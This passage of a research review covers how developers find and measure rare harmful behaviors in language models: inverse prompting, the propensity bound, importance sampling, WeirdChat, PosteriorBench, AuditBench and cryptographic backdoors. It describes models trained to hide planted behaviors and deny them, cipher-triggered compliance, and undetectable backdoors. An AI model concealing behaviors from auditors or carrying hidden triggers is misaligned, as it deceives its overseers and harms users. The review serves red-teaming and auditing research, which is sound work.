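The plain inverse alone accounted for nearly all of this. The full method added 3.5 percentage points for hallucinations and 5.2 for aberrant behaviors. It helped far more with the harmful sentences, where the plain inverse almost always failed, probably because the plain inverse learned from ordinary replies, which look much like a reply that repeats a popular misconception but not like a death threat.

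Allowing 25 attempts also makes the success rates look high. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7% would produce at least one success in 82% of cases. Pooling the 75 prompts from three rounds raised the success rate for hallucinations to 93%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that different strategies suit different behaviors, but 75 prompts from the plain inverse would also have done better than 25, and they don't report that comparison.

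Some of the successes are also less worrying than they sound, though others show a real fault. When asked how matadors provoke a bull, a question anyone might ask, the target repeats the myth that the color red angers bulls. But to elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the prompt gives a dramatic first-person account by someone who has been bitten. The target continues the story, and the reply counts as a hallucination. For the aberrant behaviors, several of the printed prompts ask the target to rewrite a text from the point of view of a person who can't throw things away. The target complies, which is a looser form of repetition. A verifier that reads only the reply can't tell whether the model has a trait or is playing a part.

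### A reward for behaviors that hardly ever occur

Preference training needs some prompts to score measurably better than others. The target model can supply a probability for an exact string, even one it would practically never produce. For a described behavior, the obvious method is to sample replies and count how many show it, but this fails when the behavior is rare. If a prompt leads to the behavior once in 10,000 replies, 100 samples contain no example 99% of the time. A prompt that is ten times as effective still scores zero about 90% of the time, so sampling rarely shows which of the two is better.

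Transluce, the nonprofit research lab where Li and colleagues did part of their work, addressed this in its June 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, which introduced the propensity bound (PRBO). The PRBO is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a description, according to *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that the method samples from a separate proposal model, which gives training a smoother reward.

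A bound of this kind follows in two standard steps. Let s(y) be a judge's score for reply y, between 0 and 1, and let P(x) be the average score of the target's replies to prompt x:

P(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) s(y)

First, replace the target's replies with replies from a proposal model r, which has instructions to show the behavior. Dividing by the proposal's own probabilities keeps the total the same:

P(x) = E[ p(y|x) s(y) / r(y|x) ], with y drawn from r

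Second, use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log P(x) ≥ E[ log p(y|x) + log s(y) − log r(y|x) ], again with y drawn from r

The right-hand side is the bound. The target no longer has to produce the behavior during training, because it only scores replies that the proposal model writes. These scores change gradually as a prompt improves, even while the behavior is far too rare to sample. The objective for investigators uses the same inequality. When both of its weights are 1, this objective gives a lower bound on log p(y) by averaging over prompts for one output, while the propensity bound averages over replies to one prompt.

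Suppose two replies show the behavior fully, and the target gives them with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, so that P(x) is 0.001. If the proposal model writes each of them half the time, the bound is 0.0008. If it writes them 80% and 20% of the time, in proportion to the target's probabilities, the bound is exactly 0.001. But if it writes each of them 45% of the time, and the other 10% of the time writes a third reply that the target gives with probability 10⁻¹², the bound drops to 0.00014.

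The gap can grow much larger with long replies, because small differences between the proposal model and the target add up. A mismatch of 0.05 per token over 200 tokens makes the bound about 22,000 times too low. A low value may therefore only mean that the proposal model writes unlikely replies, though a high value still guarantees that the behavior is at least that common after the prompt, if the judge is right and the program draws enough samples. To work as a reward, the bound only has to rank prompts in roughly the right order. The judge has to give partial credit, because a single score of zero would send the bound to minus infinity.

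Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown's summary, the agents found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to prompts that seem ordinary. Such prompts are more informative than ones that ask for the behavior, because a user might send them without wanting or expecting the result. Schwettmann describes preliminary work on which features of these prompts matter, in which researchers change one feature of the scenario at a time and measure how the behavior changes.

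### WeirdChat

In July 2026, Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of more than 1,300 behavior patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3.6 models. Each transcript is one user message and the model's reply. The behaviors range from making up a user's name to urging a user toward suicide.

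Chowdhury and colleagues searched for prompts with two methods. A white-box method, which needs access to the model itself, evolved prompts toward a chosen behavior. A black-box method generated many prompts and tested them. Both search forwards, trying prompts on the target and keeping those that work. WeirdChat is therefore good evidence that automated search finds unexpected behavior in current models, but it doesn't show that a trained inverse would find more.

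Gemma 4 31B judged the replies with a list of yes-or-no questions for each behavior. An automated search tends to find whatever a loose definition lets through, so the questions needed a lot of work. An early version of the self-harm questions counted advice to put ice on the skin. In each round of corrections, a person labeled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model rewrote the questions where the judge had disagreed with the person. The rounds continued until the judge and the person consistently agreed. This process reduces the problem that Li and colleagues had with stories and role-play, although the judge is also one of the six models under test and might overlook faults that it shares.

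The next step was to group similar prompts into patterns and sample many new replies to estimate how often each behavior occurs. New samples are needed because a search over thousands of prompts will keep some that worked once by luck, and the successful transcripts alone would make those behaviors look far too common. The estimated rates range from about 1% of replies to nearly all of them. A language model also ranked the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were.

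Some of the prompts are ordinary. When someone who had spent three hours scrubbing the kitchen floor asked for a good grout cleaner, a model called Inkling answered the question and then made a sexual advance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about whether to throw one passenger off a sinking lifeboat. Other prompts lead more strongly toward the result. A Qwen model told a user to end his life after he listed his monthly medical bills, his parents' remaining savings and his siblings' months of unpaid care, then asked for a final piece of advice. That message reads like the product of a search, but a real person in despair might write something similar, so the reply is still alarming. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why the models behave this way.

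The rates in WeirdChat estimate p(S|x), so predicting how often users will see a behavior also requires the share of users who send such prompts. That share is hard to guess for prompts like the catalog's lifeboat dilemma, which is laid out in tagged sections. A catalog of prompts with rates of 1% or more also leaves out prompts that people send all the time but that very rarely produce the behavior. In the worked example, it would list only the odd prompts (C) and miss the prompts that produce the other 80% of occurrences.

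## Estimating how often a behavior occurs

WeirdChat's rates cover only the prompts it lists, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the share of all replies that will show the behavior:

p(S) = Σₓ p(x) p(S|x)

A search for prompts doesn't give p(x) or the prompts it missed. The number of prompts it finds doesn't show how often the behavior occurs either, because searching the same model for twice as long will usually find more.

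The direct way to estimate p(S) is to draw prompts from p(x), run the model on them and count how often the behavior occurs. In the worked example with ordinary (A), unusual (B) and odd (C) prompts, the behavior follows about 2.5 prompts in 100,000. A test of 100,000 replies would show no instances of it 8% of the time, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true rate would take about 4 million replies.

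### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing from a distribution in which the behavior is more common, then correcting for the change with weights like those used earlier to resample guessed prompts. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x), the probability of drawing x from the new distribution, leaves the total the same:

p(S) = Σₓ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × p(S|x)

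This is now an average over prompts drawn from q, which a program can estimate in three steps:

1. Draw a prompt x from q and run the target model on it.
2. If the reply shows the behavior, record the weight p(x)/q(x). Otherwise record zero.
3. Repeat many times and average the records.

Suppose q draws from the three groups equally often. The weights are 2.97 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.00003 for C, and the expected weighted average is 2.5 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. The odd prompts produce a hit half the time and now make up a third of the draws, so a few hundred draws are enough to measure their contribution. But a hit after an ordinary prompt occurs only once in 300,000 draws, because q changes which prompts the model is given but not how it replies to them. Measuring that contribution with few draws requires making the rare reply more likely too.

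The best possible q is the posterior p(x, y|S) over whole transcripts, prompt and reply together. Every draw then has weight p(x, y) / p(x, y|S) = p(S), so a single draw gives the exact rate. A perfect inverse would therefore also measure rates exactly, provided we could compute the probability it assigns to the transcripts it samples.

### What the sampler leaves out

Weighting can't make up for a prompt that the sampler never proposes, as with the guesses for "Bogota". The estimate is correct only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x)p(S|x) is above zero.

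Suppose a sampler proposes only B and C, half the time each. A million draws would contain about 500 hits from B, each weighted 0.02, and 250,000 hits from C, each weighted 0.00002. The estimate is 1.5 in 100,000 instead of 2.5, because it misses the 40% of occurrences that follow ordinary prompts. It still looks very precise, because the estimated standard error is only 0.04 in 100,000 and would shrink further with more draws.

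The tester can't detect the gap from these samples. The weights of all the draws average 0.01, which means that the sampler reaches only 1% of what users send. But the average would be the same if the sampler had skipped only harmless prompts, and skipping those is what makes importance sampling efficient.

A sampler can meet the condition and still give poor estimates in practice. If it draws an ordinary prompt once in a million draws, the estimate is right on average, but a hit after an ordinary prompt has a weight of 990,000 and occurs once in 100 billion draws. A tester who makes a million draws will almost always estimate the rate at 1.5 in 100,000 and, about once in 100,000 attempts, at 99%. The investigators that Li and colleagues trained would do even worse in this example. With the settings from their main test, an investigator returns C in 99.99% of its samples, so a few thousand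 draws would give an estimate of 0.5 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value.

Drawing prompts from several sources helps here too. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow this safeguard from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and apply it to a small model that writes children's stories. If a tenth of the prompts come from p itself, no weight can exceed 10. Hits from ordinary prompts are still rare, about one in a million draws, but each adds a moderate amount to the estimate. After a few million draws, the tester would see some of these hits and know that the rest of the estimate had left something out.

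### Whose prompts the rate refers to

Even a perfect estimate holds only for the chosen p(x). If group C grows a hundredfold, as in the earlier example of people trying to break the model, the rate rises from 2.5 to 52 in 100,000 even though the model is the same.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, chose a prompt distribution for convenience. Their program draws a random point in a low-dimensional space, converts it into a sequence of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest token from a second model's vocabulary. The resulting prompts need not be sentences that someone would type. The researchers describe the probabilities they measured as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence", and found that these varied substantially with the prompt distribution. Such a distribution is useful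 for comparing models on the same prompts, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often customers will see the behavior.

Their alternative to importance sampling starts with ordinary draws, keeps the prompts that lead to the most extreme replies, and makes small random changes to them, accepting only changes that keep the replies at least that extreme. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive thresholds and a fifth of the remaining ones reach the target, the rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. With as few as 200 replies, this gave estimates of how often models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long output. The method needs a behavior that comes in degrees, such as length. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no behavior, such as whether a reply contains a slur, because there are no intermediate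 thresholds to use.

### Rare tokens in small models

In October 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the first systematic comparison of such methods for language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested how well each method could estimate how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's most likely output. They used three tiny transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and English words in random order. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

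Two of the methods were importance samplers:

- **Independent token gradients** (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target token's logit. It then draws every position separately, favoring tokens that raise the logit.
- **Metropolis–Hastings** (MHIS) scores whole prompts, with q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M is the target token's logit and T sets how strongly the sampler favors high logits. It moves from prompt to prompt by replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

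The other two methods don't search for a prompt that produces the target token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates to estimate how often the target token's logit would be the highest. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the hidden state before the last layer into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 real hidden states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of those would produce the target token.

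The table gives each method's average loss, where lower is better. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and a loss of 2.62 corresponds to one about 5 times too low or 36 times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
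| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance samplers performed best, and MHIS did better than the other methods on the largest model. Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens matter more in larger models, which would explain MHIS's lead. However, three models of this size are weak evidence for a trend. Giving QLD many more samples improved it only up to a point, so its main weakness is probably the assumption that the two parts are independent.

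These figures also make the methods look better than a real test would. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a tester would not have those probabilities. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no prompt, while QLD tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method raises a threshold in stages, as Eshra and colleagues do, but works on hidden states. It was more accurate than QLD in two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD could do better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

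Despite the results, Wu and Hilton were more interested in the methods that don't search, because a behavior's rate can be easy to estimate even when inversion is practically impossible. In one of their examples, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled code designed so that it can't feasibly be reversed. No inverse could find a prompt for a given code, but anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Nobody has shown that methods without search work for the behaviors developers worry about. As ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges, a filter could block a single dangerous token, and the serious risks involve long outputs.

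### Rare replies to one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate p(S|x), the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, using no tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful reply to 74% of them in 10,000 samples. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

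Part of that increase may come from errors by the judge, a small model fine-tuned to rate replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. No sampling method can measure a rate much lower than the judge's false-alarm rate.

Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe variant of the target to avoid drawing 10,000 replies for every prompt. To make the variant, they find the direction in the target's hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it so that the model refuses less often. They weight each harmful reply y to a prompt x by p(y|x)/q(y|x), where p is the target's probability of giving that reply and q is the variant's. The weights become very uneven if the variant differs too much from the target, so they bring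 it closer by mixing its next-token probabilities with the target's, and they can also switch to the target after the first few tokens. They search on 10% of the requests to choose how much of the direction to remove, how much to mix and when to switch.

Most estimates from 1,000 replies by the unsafe variant were close to those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They also tested sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling throughout, and its advantage was largest when the behavior was rare.

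The reference they compared against is itself noisy, though. At a true rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 replies contain about ten harmful ones, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At one in 10,000, there is only about one harmful reply. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful reply. The savings are therefore well supported for rates around one in 1,000, but some of the much smaller estimates in the paper are unchecked. One of these puts Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply at five in a trillion when someone asks how to make a person feel inferior because of their gender.

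That estimate may be far too low if the unsafe variant rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the target would. In one of the paper's examples, Llama was asked how to make a fake ID. It warned that this is illegal, then gave the steps "for educational purposes". A variant that has lost most of its tendency to refuse might skip the warning, and its samples would then miss the most common form of the behavior.

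Small changes in wording can also change the rate a lot. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For the question about gender, the worst rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated rate to 1.5 in 1,000. The starting figure may be wrong, but the effect also appeared in a check on 100 requests with 100 ordinary replies each. Llama gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewrites. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the same request in other wordings.

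They then used a sample of prompts to predict the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

When one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewrites, and the formula's predictions were accurate on the rest. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the formula works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it works for new kinds of request.

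This method samples replies to a prompt the tester supplies, rather than searching for prompts. The weighted samples show what harmful replies to that prompt look like and how common they are. The method is similar to the propensity bound from the previous section, but it estimates the rate itself instead of a lower limit. In the worked example, group A needs this kind of sampling because its prompts are easy to find but its bad replies are not. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the method with a model of ordinary users' prompts, but haven't yet done so.

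### PosteriorBench

Angell and colleagues judged their sampler by the rates it produced. Xun and colleagues at Transluce also tested whether a sampler's hits resemble the target's own. Their benchmark, PosteriorBench, released in November 2026, compares samples from many methods with the true posterior over replies to a fixed prompt.

To get the true posterior, Xun and colleagues sampled one billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. They cut the replies off at 50 tokens and labeled them for seven behaviors that a simple text search can detect, including profanity, Chinese characters, mentions of goblins and the phrase pattern "it's not X, it's Y". They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior as tasks, with rates from one in 100,000 to one in ten. For each task, the replies that show the behavior are exact samples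 from the posterior.

The benchmark scores a sampler q by comparing the distribution of its hits, q_S, with the true posterior, p_S, in both directions:

- **Coverage** is the forward KL divergence, the average of log(p_S/q_S) over *true* hits. It is large when the target produces replies that the sampler hardly ever writes.
- **Realism** is the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(q_S/p_S) over the *sampler's* hits. It is large when the sampler writes replies that the target hardly ever would.

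The two can differ widely. A sampler whose hits come from B and C in the right proportions, but never from A, has a reverse KL of only 0.5 because everything it produces is realistic. Its forward KL is infinite, or 19.6 under the benchmark's rule that no single reply can add more than 50 to the average. Calculating the forward KL requires true hits, which a tester looking for a rare behavior doesn't have. The benchmark needed a billion replies to get them.

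A sampler must also produce the behavior in at least 10% of its draws, and each draw may use at most two runs of the model. Without these limits, ordinary sampling that discards every miss would win, because the replies it keeps exactly follow the model's own distribution of replies that show the behavior. If the behavior normally occurs once in 100,000 replies, the sampler has to make it 10,000 times more frequent to reach 10%. A sampler that doesn't reach 10% gets the same score as a program that always returns the same reply.

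Xun and colleagues tested system prompts written by another language model, steering in the style of Angell and colleagues, and several ways of training the model. None achieved a low KL divergence with little compute. Prompting and steering need little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, when their KL divergences were still high. The simplest training method, fine-tuning the model on hits collected by ordinary sampling, kept improving and caught up with them after about a million runs. Five more elaborate training methods, which learn from their own samples as they go, were almost never better than plain fine-tuning with the same compute.

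The next table gives an example in which the user asks what "get sandbagged" means and the behavior is a reply with profanity. The true rate is 5.6 in 100,000. The last column gives the approximate number of draws needed to estimate the rate accurately, calculated as exp(forward KL) divided by the hit rate.

| Sampler | Runs to build | Hit rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
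| Ordinary sampling | 0 | 0.0056% | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Fine-tuned on true hits | 3.7 million | 18% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 120 |
| Best system prompt | 19,000 | 28% | 25.1 | 25.2 | 300 billion |
| Steering | 33,000 | 20% | 50.0 | 47.3 | over 10²² |

The prompted model is far worse for measuring the rate than ordinary sampling. It swears in more than a quarter of its replies, but those replies are rants, while the target mostly swears in the middle of a calm explanation of the phrase. The fine-tuned model needs very few draws, but building it took roughly 3 million ordinary replies. Those replies contain about 170 hits, enough on their own to estimate the rate to within about 8%.

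The measured errors agree with this. Xun and colleagues had each sampler estimate the rate from 960 draws. On average, estimates from the better prompting methods were off by a factor of 20 to 90, and those from the best fine-tuned samplers by a factor of about four. Samplers that needed fewer than 960 draws by the rule above usually gave close estimates. The others mostly gave rates that were too low, which is the more dangerous error before a release because it makes the behavior look rarer than it is.

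This looks much worse than the savings that Angell and colleagues report, and the choice of behavior may explain most of the difference. A model refuses or complies near the start of a reply, and a single direction in its hidden states largely controls which it does. In PosteriorBench, steering always passed the 10% rule for four of the behaviors, including profanity and Chinese characters, and always failed it for the other three: mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins and "it's not X, it's Y". A tester therefore can't assume that steering will work for a new behavior just because it worked for refusals.

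Mixing 16 good system prompts covered more of the posterior than using the best one. Letting the original model share the writing or finish the reply, as Angell and colleagues do, improved both scores for every method Xun and colleagues tried it on. Picking the prompt with the highest hit rate was a mistake. In one test, the user asked for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea* and the behavior was a mention of goblins. The prompt with the highest hit rate succeeded 99% of the time, but its forward KL was 22.7 and it produced a review that began "Goblin goblin". A prompt chosen for realism succeeded 21% of the time, with a forward KL of 8.3.

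The 10% rule also affects the scores. When Xun and colleagues lowered it to 1%, the average KL of plain fine-tuning at about 500,000 runs fell by more than half in both directions, because they could use versions of the model trained for less time. A 1% hit rate would be enough for many purposes, so the 10% rule somewhat understates how well fine-tuning works. The rule doesn't explain the failures of most of the elaborate methods, which hardly ever produced the behavior on the rarest tasks.

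The methods did worse on harder behaviors. The same small model, writing replies of up to 2,048 tokens, told the user to kill themselves in about 2 of every 10,000 replies to a question about succeeding in life without natural gifts. Every method had higher KL divergences on this behavior than on the main tasks, and an explicit instruction to produce it failed the 10% rule every time. On two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, prompting and steering were again far from the posterior. Xun and colleagues did not try the training methods on these models because of the cost.

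### From replies to prompts

PosteriorBench fixes the prompt and varies only the reply, so it includes no inverse model like those in earlier sections. If a second model imitated users, the same two divergences would measure whether a sampler finds the right prompts. The warning about hit rates also applies to prompts. The system prompt that produces goblins most reliably is unrepresentative for the same reason that an argmax search returns only the odd prompts in group C.

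Fine-tuning on true hits requires finding them first, which is hard when the behavior is rare. An inverse that reads a reply and writes a prompt may avoid this search. It can learn from every reply, since each one comes with the prompt that led to it. The tester then gives it a reply that shows the rare behavior, perhaps one written by another model. But the inverse has to be accurate for replies unlike almost anything in its training data. PosteriorBench doesn't test that, nor does it test reverse language models or investigators.

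A benchmark for prompts could follow the same plan. Its builders would draw a billion prompts from a model of users, run the target model once on each, and keep the prompts that produced the behavior. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 runs, they would keep about 10,000 prompts. These would be exact samples from the posterior over prompts under that model of users, and would include the ordinary prompts that searches miss.

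## Can self-inversion be relied on before release?

A prompt that an inverse model finds needs little trust, because the developer can run it on the target and see whether the unwanted behavior appears. Trust matters when the search finds nothing and the developer has to decide whether to release the model. To take that as good news, the developer has to assume five things:

1. Someone can describe the behavior in advance.
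2. The inverse reaches the prompts that matter.
3. Real users would send the kind of prompt it proposes.
4. The model behaves in the test as it will in use.
5. Finding nothing means that the behavior is rare.

### Describing the behavior in advance

An inverse needs an output to start from, so a developer can't use it to look for a behavior that nobody has thought of. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a model answered a question about the drawbacks of visiting Paris with warnings about "aggressive migrants". Few people would have thought to check for this failure, and the researchers found it without looking for it specifically.

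They did so by writing 12 broad principles, such as that the assistant should not be sexist, and training a model to score how badly a reply breaks each one. An inverse could also start from such principles. Broad principles cover many failures that nobody has listed, but they miss any failure that breaks none of them. For example, the model in WeirdChat that answered an English question in Russian might not have broken any of the 12.

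AuditBench, released in February 2026, tests what happens when the investigator has no description. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These behaviors include subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then admitted to the behavior when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess. An automated attacker drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the replies to remove them. The milder version trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.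 The harsher version, called KTO, also penalized the original confessions.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

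Three of the tools changed how the agent sampled from the target. The agent could write the opening words of the target's reply, have the target write a user's message, or have it continue raw text without any chat format. None of these helped by itself, and success rates were between 34.5% and 35.0%. When a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, success rose to 51.6% for reply openings, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for raw text.

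These averages combine very different results. The improved raw-text tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. Given its overall average, that means it succeeded in about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior is likely to write similar ones when it continues raw text. A model that picks up a fault by accident usually hasn't been trained on such documents, so the conversation models are probably a better guide to what a developer would face. On the conversation models with the harsher training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse.

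### Why good evidence is not enough

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses about the planted behavior. In another, a judge that was given the behavior decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent.

One reason is that the agent neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic raw-text tool, the agent never used it. Tools could also distract it. When it could read summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing program, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual. With the summaries, it recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognized a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

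Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

Inverse models probably have the same problem. Most of their scores come from tests where the researchers already knew the original prompt or the behavior they wanted. A developer who samples 100 prompts from an inverse model without knowing what is wrong with the original model has to notice which few matter.

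Another way to get a description is to train the model to give one. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviors, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behavior. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. These figures seem to predate a correction to some of the benchmark's models. After the correction, the best other tool reached 58%, so the real advantage may be small.

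A self-report can also describe a behavior without identifying its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The add-on's reports often revealed that the models would comply, but never mentioned the cipher. An inverse could then search for prompts that lead to the reported behavior.

However, the reports can be wrong. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that when this add-on missed a planted behavior, more than 95% of its reports described behaviors the model did not have. Their own version detected all seven planted behaviors and made roughly half as many false reports, but it needs the developer's fine-tuning data.

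### Does a model that hides a behavior also hide it as an inverse?

Training against confession teaches a model not to reveal its behavior when it writes as the assistant, but may not affect what it writes as the user. The clearest example in AuditBench is the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behavior. When the agent had the model write user messages from varied starting points, the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the milder training against confession, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the version trained on conversations.

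The second figure is surprising because the model learned something about who was asking, even though Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to predict only the assistant's words when they planted behaviors through conversations.

The agent learned what kind of user the model expected, which is evidence about the model's prior over prompts and only indirectly about its posterior. None of the tools gave the model an unwanted reply and asked which prompt had led to it, so AuditBench doesn't show how well a model that conceals a behavior would recover the prompt from a given reply.

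After the harsher training against confession, models trained on documents still revealed enough in raw text, outside the assistant's role, for the agent to succeed in 82.6% of runs. The tools barely helped with models trained on conversations, perhaps because those models had never learned to describe the behavior in words.

Concealment is a greater danger when the target proposes prompts than when it only scores them. A model that avoids a subtle topic as the assistant might also avoid it when asked for prompts, so the developer would see only harmless suggestions. Scores are harder to fake because p(y|x) comes from the same probabilities the target uses to write a reply. If the target would give a user the unwanted reply, the score for that reply must reflect it.

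Having a different model propose the prompts, as is done when the target refuses to suggest them, therefore removes one opportunity for concealment. But someone still has to supply the right prompt, and for some behaviors that is impossible.

### Triggers that nobody can compute backwards

Suppose a model behaves normally unless a function H scrambles the prompt into one particular 256-bit code. Checking a prompt takes one calculation of H. If H is as hard to reverse as SHA-256, finding a matching prompt would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses, and a near miss would look the same as any other failure. Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse are called one-way functions. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

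The posterior over prompts is well defined here, since all of its probability is on the prompts that match the code, but no efficient inverse could sample from it. More training wouldn't help, because the inverse's training data would never include a match.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker could build such a trigger into a classifier. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company makes the model approve any application that contains a valid digital signature, which can be hidden in small details such as the last digits of the loan amount. Software can check the signature with a public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce one. The company could then sell loan approvals.

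They proved that someone who can query both the original and altered models cannot find a single input on which the two differ, unless they can break the signature scheme. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help someone make a new one. Someone who inspected the network might discover the check, but would still need the secret key to pass it.

A second construction tampers with the random numbers that training starts from, and is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, but the proofs don't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

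Most developers are more worried about accidental faults than about signatures, and accidental faults enter a model through its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger rule cannot be cryptographically hard if it enters the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on 1,000 labeled examples produces a model that recognizes the triggers, anyone with 1,000 examples of the same kind can repeat the training. The resulting model will recognize the triggers too, so the rule cannot be too hard to learn from examples.

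Kaneko tested two rules, each dependent on a secret key, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could reconstruct it when the key was a single position in the prompt, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

Reconstructing a trigger rule helps a developer much less before release than after an incident, because it requires labeled examples of triggers. A password of six random tokens is trivial to learn from examples, but without them a developer would have to search about 4 × 10³⁰ possibilities, given a vocabulary of 128,000. Kaneko likewise limits the result to reconstructing a trigger rule and excludes finding a first trigger.

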